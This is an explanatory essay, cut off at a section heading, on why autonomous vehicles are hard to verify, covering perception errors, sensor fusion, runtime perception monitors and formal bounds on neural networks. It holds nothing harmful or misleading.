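# Sensing, fast reaction and planning as obstacles to trusting autonomous systems

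## What does it take to trust a machine that decides for itself?

An autonomous system is a machine that works out for itself how to reach a goal that people have set, with little human intervention. Driverless cars are the best-known example. Engineers are also developing systems that follow pipelines along the seabed, inspect mines and nuclear plants, or catch debris in orbit. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, list the usual reasons for building such machines: the site is too remote for direct control or too dangerous for people, or the work is too long and repetitive or needs faster reactions than a human's.

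The same independence makes it hard to show in advance that the machine will behave as intended. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), written jointly by specialists in robotics and software verification, still lists the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved issue. Much of the difficulty lies in three tasks the machine must perform. Perception turns raw sensor signals into an estimate of the state of the world. Reactive control computes the next action from the current estimate, within a short fixed deadline and without looking far ahead. Planning chooses a sequence of actions by reasoning about how they will affect progress toward a goal. A self-driving car needs all three to get past a single pedestrian, and each is hard to check for a different reason.

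### Autonomy and automation

A robot arm in an assembly plant may run all day without anyone touching it, but *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) classes it as automated rather than autonomous. The plant controls the arm's surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict everything it will do, including the choices it makes. A delivery robot on a street meets dogs, scaffolding and children. Its designers cannot list every situation in advance and program a response to each, so they give it a goal and a method for choosing actions. On this definition, whether a machine is autonomous depends largely on its surroundings and has little to do with its intelligence.

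In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) measure a system's autonomy by its level and its scope. The level depends on how closely a human has to stand by, and the scope depends on how much the machine does. A vacuum cleaner that also schedules its own cleaning has a wider scope than one that only crosses the room and avoids the furniture. Designers can often raise the level by narrowing the scope, as when a driverless taxi keeps to one city and stops running in heavy snow.

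### Trust and the evidence for it

Trust is a person's attitude towards a machine, as distinct from the machine's trustworthiness. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic equipment, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. The review distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. For example, an operator may trust an autopilot and still fly by hand because switching it on takes too long.

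Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, so that people rely on the system where it is capable and nowhere else. Overtrust leads to what Lee and See call misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to what they call disuse, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

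Lee and See also ask for specificity, meaning that trust should vary with the function and the moment, not just be right on average. Suppose a car keeps its lane well at any hour but detects people poorly in bad light. A passenger with well-calibrated trust would rely on its steering at dusk but keep watching for pedestrians.

Their account is about operators, who can choose whether to engage the automation. Pedestrians don't have that choice, and in practice passengers in a car without a steering wheel don't either. For a driverless car, the company that releases it and the authority that permits it have to do most of the calibrating. In June 2026 a vehicle-standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared method of validation, according to UN News' *New global rules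 clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

Regulators and manufacturers need evidence for such decisions, and engineers produce it through verification and validation. Verification shows that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. Validation shows that the specification is right for the people and setting concerned. NASA's systems engineering guidance describes verification as proof of compliance with every "shall" statement, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration, and validation as showing that the product does its intended job in its intended environment. A car specified to stop for every pedestrian in its lane could pass verification but fail validation, because it would also stop for a police officer who was waving it through.

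*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that the specification has to exist first, and for autonomous systems it often does not. Fisher and colleagues explain that nobody wrote down everything a competent pilot or driver does, because regulators could assume that the people these machines replace had common sense and wanted to stay alive. Software has to be explicitly required to notice that a wing has come off, which a pilot would do without instruction.

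### A pedestrian at dusk

Suppose a car is driving itself down a city street at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) as the light fades. A pedestrian in a dark coat has stepped into the lane ahead and stopped. The car has to meet a requirement that Leahy and colleagues use as an illustration: if there is a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet (about 3 metres) away. Meeting it raises questions about signals (which pixels show a pedestrian?), decisions (stop, or go round?) and execution (how hard to brake, and when?).

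Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe a system of this kind with one equation:

x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( h( x(t), e ) ) )

Here x(t) is the true state of the world at time step t. For the car, the gap to the pedestrian and the car's speed are enough to describe that state. The environment e stands for conditions such as light, fog and rain. The perception module h, which includes the sensors and the software that interprets their readings, estimates the true state under those conditions. The controller g turns the estimate into a command to the brakes and steering. The physics f turns the present state and the command into the next state, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the car's actions change what its sensors will read next.

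An invented example shows how the parts depend on one another. If the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, it needs 18.75 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. With the 3-metre margin added, a controller that brakes fully at a gap of 21.75 metres just meets the requirement. (This ignores the distance the car covers between readings, which is 1.5 metres at ten readings a second.) Now suppose dusk causes h to overestimate every distance by a fifth. The controller brakes when the estimate reaches 21.75 metres, but the true gap is then about 18.1 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian at 2.7 metres per second. The controller has no fault and would pass any test that fed it true distances.

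Much of the research on proving such loops safe has assumed that the controller receives true distances. According to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), the literature has focused on controllers that observe the state exactly, but no formula gives the camera image for each state. Miao and colleagues add that established mathematics would apply to the whole loop if the perception module h were perfect or had reasonable error bounds. Learned perception modules do not come with such bounds.

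Two ideas from that mathematics recur throughout the subject. The first is the reachable set, which contains every state a system can get into from a given set of starting states. If the car can start anywhere from 40 to 60 metres from the pedestrian, at any speed up to 15 metres per second and in any light from noon to dusk, its reachable set contains every pair of gap and speed that can follow. The car is safe for those starts and conditions if the gap is never less than 3 metres in any of those pairs. Even this toy example has infinitely many starts, so no series of test drives can try them all.

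An invariant is a set of states that the system, once inside, never leaves. If engineers can find an invariant that contains the starting states and no unsafe ones, they don't need to compute the reachable set. A natural candidate for the car is the set of states in which the gap is at least 3 metres plus the stopping distance, v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the braking rate. Full braking keeps the car inside this set, because each metre travelled shortens both the gap and the remaining stopping distance by a metre. Miao and colleagues use the term control invariant set for a set of safe states from each of which some action leads to another state in the set. The controller has to choose that action using its estimate of the state, and if it overestimates distances by a fifth, the car leaves the set before it begins to brake. A pedestrian who starts walking would complicate matters further,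 because the state would also need to include the person's position and velocity.

Whether a safety claim holds also depends on which values of e it covers. Carmakers set that range with an operational design domain, the conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic in which a system is designed to work. A domain might include lit city streets at up to 60 km/h in dry weather and exclude fog. The boundary can be hard to set at dusk, because light fades gradually. Leahy and colleagues add that engineers still need methods to tell whether a car has left its operating conditions or its own model of those conditions is wrong.

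The controller g always works towards a target set by the planner, such as holding 50 km/h in the lane, stopping 3 metres short of the obstacle, or passing on the left at walking pace. It can be written as g_p, where p is the current plan. The same estimate of a pedestrian then leads to different commands under different plans. The planner also uses the output of h, so if h misses a pedestrian, both the planner and the controller have the wrong input. Plans range from the next few seconds to the whole journey. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that the car industry's standard definition of the driving task includes the real-time operational and tactical functions but excludes the strategic ones. Going round the pedestrian is a tactical choice and picking the route home is a strategic one, but both take planning because they depend on comparing the future effects of actions.

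### Where the division comes from

*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), a history by a roboticist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes the dominant robot design of the early 1980s as sense-plan-act. A sensing system built a model of the world, a planner used the model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system carried out the plan. Information flowed only in that direction. Researchers put nearly all their effort into modelling and planning because they thought execution was easy.

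Robots of this design did badly outside tidy laboratories. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready. When a step didn't go as the planner expected, the robot carried on with the next one even though it no longer made sense. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome", after the researcher who has to chase the robot and press its emergency stop.

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, objected to dividing robot control into a chain of sensing, mapping, planning, execution and motor control. A builder has to finish a version of every link before the robot can run at all, and a change to one link may force changes to its neighbours. Brooks divided the problem by behaviour instead. The lowest layer, level 0, only avoids contact with objects. Level 1 makes the robot wander, level 2 sends it towards places that look reachable,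 and level 3 builds a map and plans routes. The layers continue up to level 7, where the robot reasons about how objects behave and changes its plans accordingly. Each layer, together with those below it, forms a complete control system from sensors to motors. A higher layer can suppress the signals of a lower one, which gave the design its name, subsumption. The lower layer keeps running, so the robot still does something sensible if the higher layer is late with an answer.

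By Gat's account, subsumption robots were "zipping around the lab" while their predecessors were still computing. Herbert, a robot that fetched soda cans from offices, showed their limits. Gat found no record of Herbert ever completing the whole task without a mistake, and by 1998 no subsumption robot had surpassed it. Higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so engineers could not design the layers independently or change a low one safely. Avoiding memory also caused problems. A robot that reacts only to its present sonar reading will drive into a wall it detected a moment earlier if the sound bounces off at an angle and no echo returns. A self-driving car needs the same kind of memory to keep track of a pedestrian who passes behind a parked van.

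Around 1990 at least three research groups, working more or less independently, combined reaction and deliberation in similar three-layer architectures. In Gat's version, a controller runs feedback loops that tightly couple sensors to motors, and each pass through a loop must finish within a short fixed time. A sequencer chooses which loop to run and responds when something goes wrong. A deliberator handles slow computation such as planning, and the robot may switch behaviour several times before it finishes. Gat sorts the layers by what they store. The controller stores almost nothing, the sequencer stores information about the past, and the deliberator works with predictions of the future. He also argues that nobody can build a controller that never fails on a real robot, so he recommends that controllers detect their own failures.

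Similar divisions are still in use. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle for inspecting pipes and cables, whose designers gave it separate perception, planning and control functions.

### A technique for each layer

Fisher, Dennis and Webster saw in layered designs a way to divide the labour of verification. They proposed a different kind of analysis for each layer:

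- For the high-level decision-maker, which they call the agent, they use formal verification, meaning mathematical and logical methods that cover all of its possible behaviours.
- For continuous control, such as an autopilot, they recommend mathematical analysis together with tests in simulation.
- For the hardware that touches the world, including sensors and motors, they recommend tests in real environments.

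The proposal relies on the observation that an agent rarely acts on exact sensor values. It acts on alerts, such as "obstacle closer than the threshold", which are either on or off. A vehicle has a huge and potentially infinite number of physical states, but the alerts reduce these to a discrete set of situations. A model checker, a program that automatically explores every state of a finite model, can therefore check every combination of alerts for a bad choice by the agent. The engineers don't need a model of the street for this step because they let the alerts arrive in any pattern.

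Fisher, Dennis and Webster verify that the agent never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, but they say this guarantee covers only the agent's decisions, not what happens afterwards. If the detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, an agent that believes the lane is clear will drive on, and the model checker will report no error. They defend this limit by arguing that no model of the real world can be exact, and that people judge human drivers in much the same way, by whether they made a competent choice with the information available.

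The comparison omits the eyesight test that human drivers must also pass. An equivalent test has no obvious place in the 2013 scheme. Sensors belong to the hardware layer and neural networks are listed among the techniques of the control layer, so a trained network that turns images into the agent's beliefs doesn't clearly belong to either. In *Assured Autonomy*, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) treat perception separately. They thought it might be possible to verify a control module formally but expected that neural perception would have to be verified statistically.

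The later scheme by Fisher and colleagues refines the upper part of the structure. A reactions layer holds the low-level feedback loops, a rules layer holds explicit descriptions of required behaviour, and a principles layer applies when the rules don't cover a situation or would lead to a bad result. Their examples from aviation are the autopilot, the rules of the air and airmanship. In the dusk example, the braking loop belongs to the reactions layer, and the duty to give way belongs to the rules layer. If the car cannot stop in time and the oncoming lane is empty, the choice to cross the centre line belongs to the principles layer.

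Separating rules from principles lets an investigator tell apart breaches that look the same from outside. A car may exceed the speed limit because it holds a false belief about the limit, or because it has calculated that speeding up is the only way to avoid a crash. The two cases call for different repairs, and a regulator may want to forbid the deliberate breach too. Fisher and colleagues note that German law, when they wrote, did not allow drivers to break the speed limit even in life-threatening situations. Perception again has no layer of its own, because the scheme classifies decisions and takes the beliefs behind them as given.

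Fisher and colleagues chose the word "framework" over "architecture" partly because a system's software may not follow the same three layers. Similarly, perception, reactive control and planning are functions a machine has to perform, but they need not be separate pieces of software. In some recent vehicles, a single neural network performs all three. Even where the software is separate, combining the evidence about each part is not enough to assess the whole car. An engineer would still have to show different things for each function.

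| Function | Its job in the dusk example | What makes it hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (h) | Turn images into an estimate such as "person, 40 metres ahead" | Nobody can write down exactly which images show a person, or how light and weather alter them, so engineers lack a full specification to check against |
| Reactive control (g) | Set the brakes and steering many times a second | Gap and speed vary continuously, which gives infinitely many states, and the deadline leaves no time to check each action before the car carries it out |
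| Planning (the target that g pursues) | Choose between stopping and going round | The planner forms its plan on the road, after testing has ended, and from beliefs that may be false |

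## Why is it hard to say whether a system has read its sensors correctly?

Engineers have a well-tested theory for sensors that measure a single quantity, such as distance. It treats each reading as the true value plus random noise. The manufacturer measures the noise by pointing the sensor at targets at known distances. The usual measure of noise is the variance, which is the average squared error. A sensor with a variance of 4 square metres is typically off by about 2 metres, the square root of the variance (called the standard deviation).

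Sensor fusion combines several readings into one estimate. The standard rule weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, so a sensor with a quarter of the variance gets four times the weight. Suppose the car in the dusk example measures the gap to the pedestrian with two sensors whose error variances are 4 and 1. Their weights are 0.2 and 0.8. If the errors are independent, the variance of the fused estimate is

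0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.8

which is better than either sensor alone. A Kalman filter, the standard tool for tracking moving objects, applies this rule over and over. It predicts where the pedestrian should be by now, treats the prediction as one more reading with a variance of its own, and combines it with the new measurements.

Now suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because hard braking tilts both sensors towards the road. (A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 that they rise and fall together.) The variance of the weighted sum gains an extra term, twice the product of the two weights and the covariance. The covariance is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, so the true variance is

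0.8 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.12

This is worse than using the better sensor alone. At this correlation, the best weight for the noisier sensor is exactly zero. The filter still reports a variance of 0.8, because it calculates that figure from its settings without checking it against the actual errors. If engineers add a safety margin of three reported standard deviations, about 2.7 metres, normally distributed errors will exceed it about four times as often as the engineers planned.

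Averaging a sensor's readings over time doesn't remove an error that stays the same. Averaging a hundred independent readings cuts the variance a hundredfold, but if the sensor overestimates distances by a fifth at dusk, the average of its dusk readings will also be too high by a fifth.

Carmakers often combine cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, because these sensors have different weaknesses. Glare can blind a camera, for example, while radar works in the dark and copes well with bad weather. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort these sensors' faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, which combine several causes. They found no systematic catalogue of the combined faults, and most public datasets for difficult driving conditions cover only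 weather. Combining sensor data can also hide a fault, because a method that gives less weight to a degraded sensor may keep the estimate usable but doesn't by itself show which sensor has failed or why.

### No formula for a pedestrian

An engineer with a tape measure can check whether a distance sensor meets a specification such as "within half a metre of the true value in 99% of readings, up to 100 metres". A full specification for a pedestrian detector, which turns an image into a list of labelled boxes, would have to determine, for every possible image, whether it shows a pedestrian and where. There are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels with 256 levels per colour, a number with more than four million digits. Nobody has written a rule that picks out the ones with people in them, who may be crouching, carrying a door or standing half behind a van, so engineers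 train networks on labelled examples instead.

The labelled images then have to serve as the specification, but they define the right answer only for the images in the set.

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) list the difficulty of specifying correct behaviour among five obstacles to proving AI systems correct. Formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. They conclude that this property is hard, and perhaps impossible, to write for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. They propose that engineers instead specify the behaviour of the whole car, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while it is moving. That property is easy to state without referring to any learned component. For testing the perception module, they think an approximate specification,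 inferred from the module's behaviour, could be enough.

This approach shows which perception errors matter. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist is an error in any test of labels, but it may not change when the car brakes. Overestimating a 100-metre gap by a fifth does no harm if the estimate improves as the car approaches, while the same error at 22 metres causes a collision. Perception contracts, which define the safe readings for each true state, build on the same idea.

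However, proving that the car keeps its distance still requires a model of which images the camera will deliver when someone is standing 40 metres away at dusk. The model has to include everything that affects those images, including clothing, street lamps, wet tarmac and dirt on the lens. Most of the difficulty has moved from the property to this model of the environment. Engineers no longer have to say which images show a pedestrian, but they do have to say which images a street with a pedestrian in it can produce, and nobody has a complete answer to either question.

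Seshia and colleagues treat environment modelling as a separate obstacle. They write that it may be impossible even to define all the variables of a city street in rush hour, let alone all its behaviours. Verifiers traditionally deal with such uncertainty by over-approximating, which means including more behaviours in the model than can really occur, so that a proof covers all the ones that can. On a street this would raise so many false alarms that verification would be useless. For example, a model that allows any camera image at any moment also allows a sharp picture of an empty road when a pedestrian is standing in it, and no camera-guided car could be verified as safe under that model. Leahy and colleagues add that designers can't model aspects of the environment they don't know about.

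To deal with this, Seshia and colleagues propose that engineers work out which assumptions about the environment are sufficient for the property to hold, and that the car monitor those assumptions as it drives. Monitoring is plausible for an assumption such as "no vehicle nearby is doing more than 80 km/h", as long as the sensors measure speed correctly. It is much less plausible for "the camera never misses a pedestrian for more than half a second", because the car would need another way to detect the pedestrian.

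Specifying the whole system is still worthwhile. A simulator records where every pedestrian is, so engineers can use it to test whether the car keeps its distance without having to define "pedestrian" in pixels. The result applies to real streets only as far as the simulated images resemble real ones.

### When the street differs from the data

Statistical testing does not require an environment model because it samples the world directly. If a detector finds 95% of the pedestrians in a large random sample of images, it should find about 95% in new images from the same source. This inference does not hold under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used for training or testing and the data the system receives in use.

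A change in the kind of image can greatly affect how well a network detects objects, and the effect is hard to predict. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, ran the object detector YOLOv8 on several collections of images. It found 64.3% of the people in ordinary photographs, 24.9% in sketches and 13.2% in cartoons. In images with rain, snow or fog it found 66.1%, slightly more than in the ordinary photographs. The comparison is rough because the collections show different scenes, but a change that is obvious to a person evidently does not always make a network perform worse.

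Rare objects cause a related problem, because no test set can contain every kind. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows LiDAR scans of roads with armchairs, fallen branches, packages and yoga mats on them. Each is unlikely to turn up on a given day, but there are so many kinds that a large fleet will keep meeting new ones.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how much data engineers would need to show that an automated car's perception is safe enough for German roads. People in Germany drive at least 250 million kilometres for each fatal accident they cause. If an automated car should be ten times safer, and perception errors may account for half of its fatal accidents, those errors may cause at most one fatal accident per 5 billion kilometres. To support that claim with 95% confidence,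 engineers would need about 15 billion kilometres of test driving without such an accident. Even in the paper's cheapest scenario, with one labelled image for every ten metres, the labelling would cost more than a trillion euros.

Redundancy seems to reduce the amount of testing required. If a car has two perception systems and either can detect a pedestrian, the car misses the pedestrian only when both fail. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply, and by the same arithmetic each system needs only about 260,000 kilometres of testing.

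As with the two distance sensors, the benefit of a second network depends on how independent its errors are from those of the first. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks with different data, architectures and starting weights on small image datasets, and the errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation of nearly 0.6. If two networks each fail on 1% of images, independent failures would coincide on 0.01% of images. At a correlation of 0.6, they coincide on about 0.6%, so adding the second network removes only about 40% of the first one's failures. Special training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to achieve the promised reduction in test data. The 0.6 figure comes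 from toy problems and is weak evidence about real cars, but an engineer who wants to rely on independence still needs test data to measure it.

### Misses in a row

Successive frames from one camera are also far from independent. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and the car processes ten frames a second while travelling at 15 metres per second. If the detector misses ten frames in a row, the car covers 15 metres without detecting the pedestrian. If the misses were independent, this would happen in about one in 10^13 ten-frame sequences (0.05^10). If one cause, such as glare, lasts through all ten frames, it can happen in as many as 5% of sequences. A test that scores each frame separately gives the same 95% detection rate in both cases.

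*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated one car following another and found that the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall share of frames with a detection. Even with a low detection rate, the following car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

Short gaps in detection do less harm because most systems have a tracker, software that keeps a record of objects from one frame to the next. It eventually has to drop objects that are no longer detected, or the record would fill up with objects that are no longer there. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash.

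A system may also treat an object it has lost and detected again as a new one. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulated highway drives in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. Collisions followed in 27.3% of runs, after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. Uber's test car also discarded an object's history before its fatal crash in Arizona in 2018.

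### Catching perception faults on the road

Since testing can't rule out such errors, engineers add monitors that look for signs of them while the car drives. A monitor doesn't have access to the truth either, so it relies on indirect evidence, such as disagreement between sensors.

In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) tried this on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. Apollo detects obstacles separately by camera, LiDAR and radar and then fuses the results, which gives four lists of obstacles and six pairs to compare. For each pair, the monitor checked whether, in the area both lists covered, they contained the same number of obstacles, whether matching obstacles were less than 2.5 metres apart, and whether matching obstacles had the same label. These 18 tests ran every 0.3 seconds through ten difficult scenes, including an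 overturned truck, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and two turkeys. The researchers varied the time of day and added rain and fog.

Noticing a fault was easier than locating it. A rule that raised an alarm whenever any test failed was correct for 89% of the 165 samples held back for testing. To locate faults, the researchers trained a probabilistic model that combined all the test results. It was 93% accurate, but that figure includes cases where it correctly reported no fault in a component. Of the faults it reported, 85% were real, and it found only 67% of the faults present.

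They then tried a scene the model had not been trained on, in which a deer crossed the road. The radar detected the deer and the camera didn't, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. But as the car got closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the LiDAR's. The camera and LiDAR both missed the deer, so their lists agreed and the alarm stopped for a few metres. Ten repeats in different light and weather produced no false alarms, although zero in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 26% per run.

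The silent stretch shows how correlated errors affect a monitor, because sensors that fail together also agree. Antonante and colleagues calculated that a non-probabilistic version of their method is guaranteed to identify up to five simultaneous faults correctly if a test always fails when anything it compares is faulty. That number falls to three if a test may pass or fail when everything it compares is faulty, and to zero under still weaker assumptions. Complexity is a further limit, because a monitor as elaborate as the main system would itself need checking. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) acknowledges that a simpler monitor can detect only some of the main system's errors, and that checking for missed or phantom objects requires a redundant sensor.

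A monitor can also look for inconsistency over time, such as a pedestrian who suddenly disappears from the detector's output. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, wrote a rule that the detector must recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They tested it in a simulator on 100 ordinary scenes and 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult scenes, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, glare hid a pedestrian from the detector for 12 consecutive frames, and the monitor raised the alarm because it had been tracking a person nearby who suddenly disappeared. This check would not have worked for someone who first came into view during the glare, because the monitor would not have been tracking them.

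In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that forbids labelling a real pedestrian "statue". The rule is easy to check in a simulator, but on a street the monitor would first have to determine what is really a pedestrian, and nobody has a specification for that.

The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenes, so Yang and Wang calculate, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at most 3.6% per scene. This is good evidence for a prototype but weak evidence for a product, because a rate of 3.6% would mean about two needless emergency manoeuvres an hour if each scene lasted a minute.

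Other monitors look for unfamiliar inputs, on the theory that networks fail on things unlike their training data. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) uses a large general-purpose image model to check each object that a detector reports. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar objects, it misses 6.56% of unfamiliar ones. The detector had mislabelled most of the wrongly flagged objects or placed them where there was nothing, so the flags could still be useful. Such averages can hide large differences. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) found that a single threshold gives very different false-alarm rates depending on an object's size in the image and whether it touches the edge. LiDAR monitors have similar trouble with clutter, and *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that earlier methods flagged tree trunks in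 forests as anomalies.

Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign of failure. Zimmermann and colleagues used several monitors of this kind to reject images in which YOLOv8 might have missed someone. On ordinary photographs, three standard methods raised the share of people detected in the accepted images from 64.3% to at most 65.5%. Most of the missed people were evidently in images that didn't look unusual, and were perhaps small or partly hidden. Conversely, a car may encounter an inflatable dinosaur for the first time and still detect every pedestrian around it.

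Zimmermann and colleagues therefore trained a monitor directly on the detector's failures. It compares the detector's internal signals with those of a general vision network and learns which mismatches go with a missed person. When set to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone, the monitor raised the share of people detected in accepted images to 84.5%. In rain, snow and fog, when a driver would most want the monitor to work, the same threshold raised that share only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor reduced the share of people missed by 57% in ordinary photographs and by 16% in bad weather.

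Results on driving data are weaker. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a LiDAR detector's internal signals over several frames for signs that it had missed a road user in the 50 metres ahead. The detector missed at least one in 15.25% of the 6,019 test frames. To catch 95% of those frames, the monitor also had to flag 75.9% of the frames with no miss, slightly better than the 81.8% for a version that looked at single frames. When the monitor is set to catch only half of the misses, this false alarm rate falls to 23.9%. But frames with no miss are so much more common that nearly three in four alarms are still false, too many for a car to brake at each one. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight supplementary signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

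The detector's own confidence scores were worse than guessing for finding frames with a missed object. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect that these frames tend to contain more objects and therefore have higher top scores. An object that the detector has missed entirely may have no score.

Most of these figures come from simulators or recorded data. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines a comparison of different perception networks with a search for unfamiliar scenes. It has so far been evaluated only qualitatively, with tests on public roads to follow. But Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires human supervision, has used a perception monitor on public roads for years. Tesla began to drop radar in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone, so the system can't check them against another kind of sensor. Tesla added software meant to detect when the cameras see poorly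 and warn the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road-safety regulator, lists nine crashes in which Tesla's FSD software may have failed, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. The agency believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Its investigation was still open in July 2026, when it asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how long passes between the first sign of poor visibility and the alert, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

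## What can be proved about a vehicle that steers by a neural network's reading of images?

Tests and monitors can find perception errors, but they can't show that none remain. Mathematical proof could in principle, because a trained network is a fixed formula made of multiplications, additions and a few simple functions. Engineers can now prove a good deal about such a formula on its own. Proving things about a moving vehicle is harder, because its actions determine which image the camera captures next. Every proof about the whole loop of camera, network and vehicle relies on an assumption about images that nobody has been able to prove.

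### Bounds on a network's output

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. For an image classifier, the set might contain every image that differs from a particular photograph of a pedestrian by at most two brightness levels in each colour of each pixel, and the property might be that the label stays "pedestrian". There are too many images to run the network on each one, since even a 32-by-32-pixel photograph has about 5^3072 such variants, a number with more than 2,000 digits. A verifier instead calculates limits on the output for the whole set at once.

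The simplest method pushes intervals through the network one layer at a time. Many layers end in a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A toy network with one input is enough to see the method at work:

y = ReLU(x) − x, for x between −1 and 1

If x lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and −x lies between −1 and 1. Adding these ranges puts y = ReLU(x) − x between −1 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because y is 0 when x is positive and −x when x is negative. The calculated range always contains the true one, so the method is sound, meaning that it never approves a network that breaks the property. But the calculated range is too wide because the method bounds each term separately, even though both depend on the same x. For y to reach −1, x would have to be 1 in one term and at most 0 in the other.

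Suppose the property is that y never falls below −0.5. The range from −1 to 2 is too wide to settle this, so the verifier splits the inputs at x = 0 and checks each half. For negative x, ReLU(x) is 0, so y equals −x and lies between 0 and 1. For positive x, ReLU(x) is x, so y is x − x, which is 0. Neither half goes below −0.5, which proves the property. The verifier has to keep track of formulas to establish that x − x is 0. With intervals alone, the positive half would give −1 to 1, and it would take another split at x = 0.5 to raise the lower limit to −0.5.

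Modern tools use straight lines as bounds, which preserves some of the connection between the terms. ReLU(x) is never below the line ax, for any slope a from 0 to 1. So y is at least ax − x, whose lowest value is a − 1. A slope of 0 gives −1, the same bound that intervals give, while a slope of 1 gives the true minimum of 0 without any splitting. In a real network the slopes of thousands of ReLUs interact, and even the best combination usually leaves a gap below the true minimum, so the verifier has to split. If n ReLUs could each be active or inactive, there are up to 2^n combinations, so the verifier chooses its splits carefully and drops a branch as soon as the bounds prove the property there.

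The strongest tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, tunes the slopes automatically and builds each split into its bounds. It won the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, in the other 1,182. Vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108 problems settled.

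A verifier is software and may have bugs. The organisers counted no incorrect answers from Vibecheck, one from the winner and 94 from the tool in fourth place. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but an unjustified claim of proof can be detected only if another tool finds a counterexample or the right answer is known in advance. For this reason, the competition includes some artificial problems with known answers. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring tools to supply proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal.

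### How small the problems are

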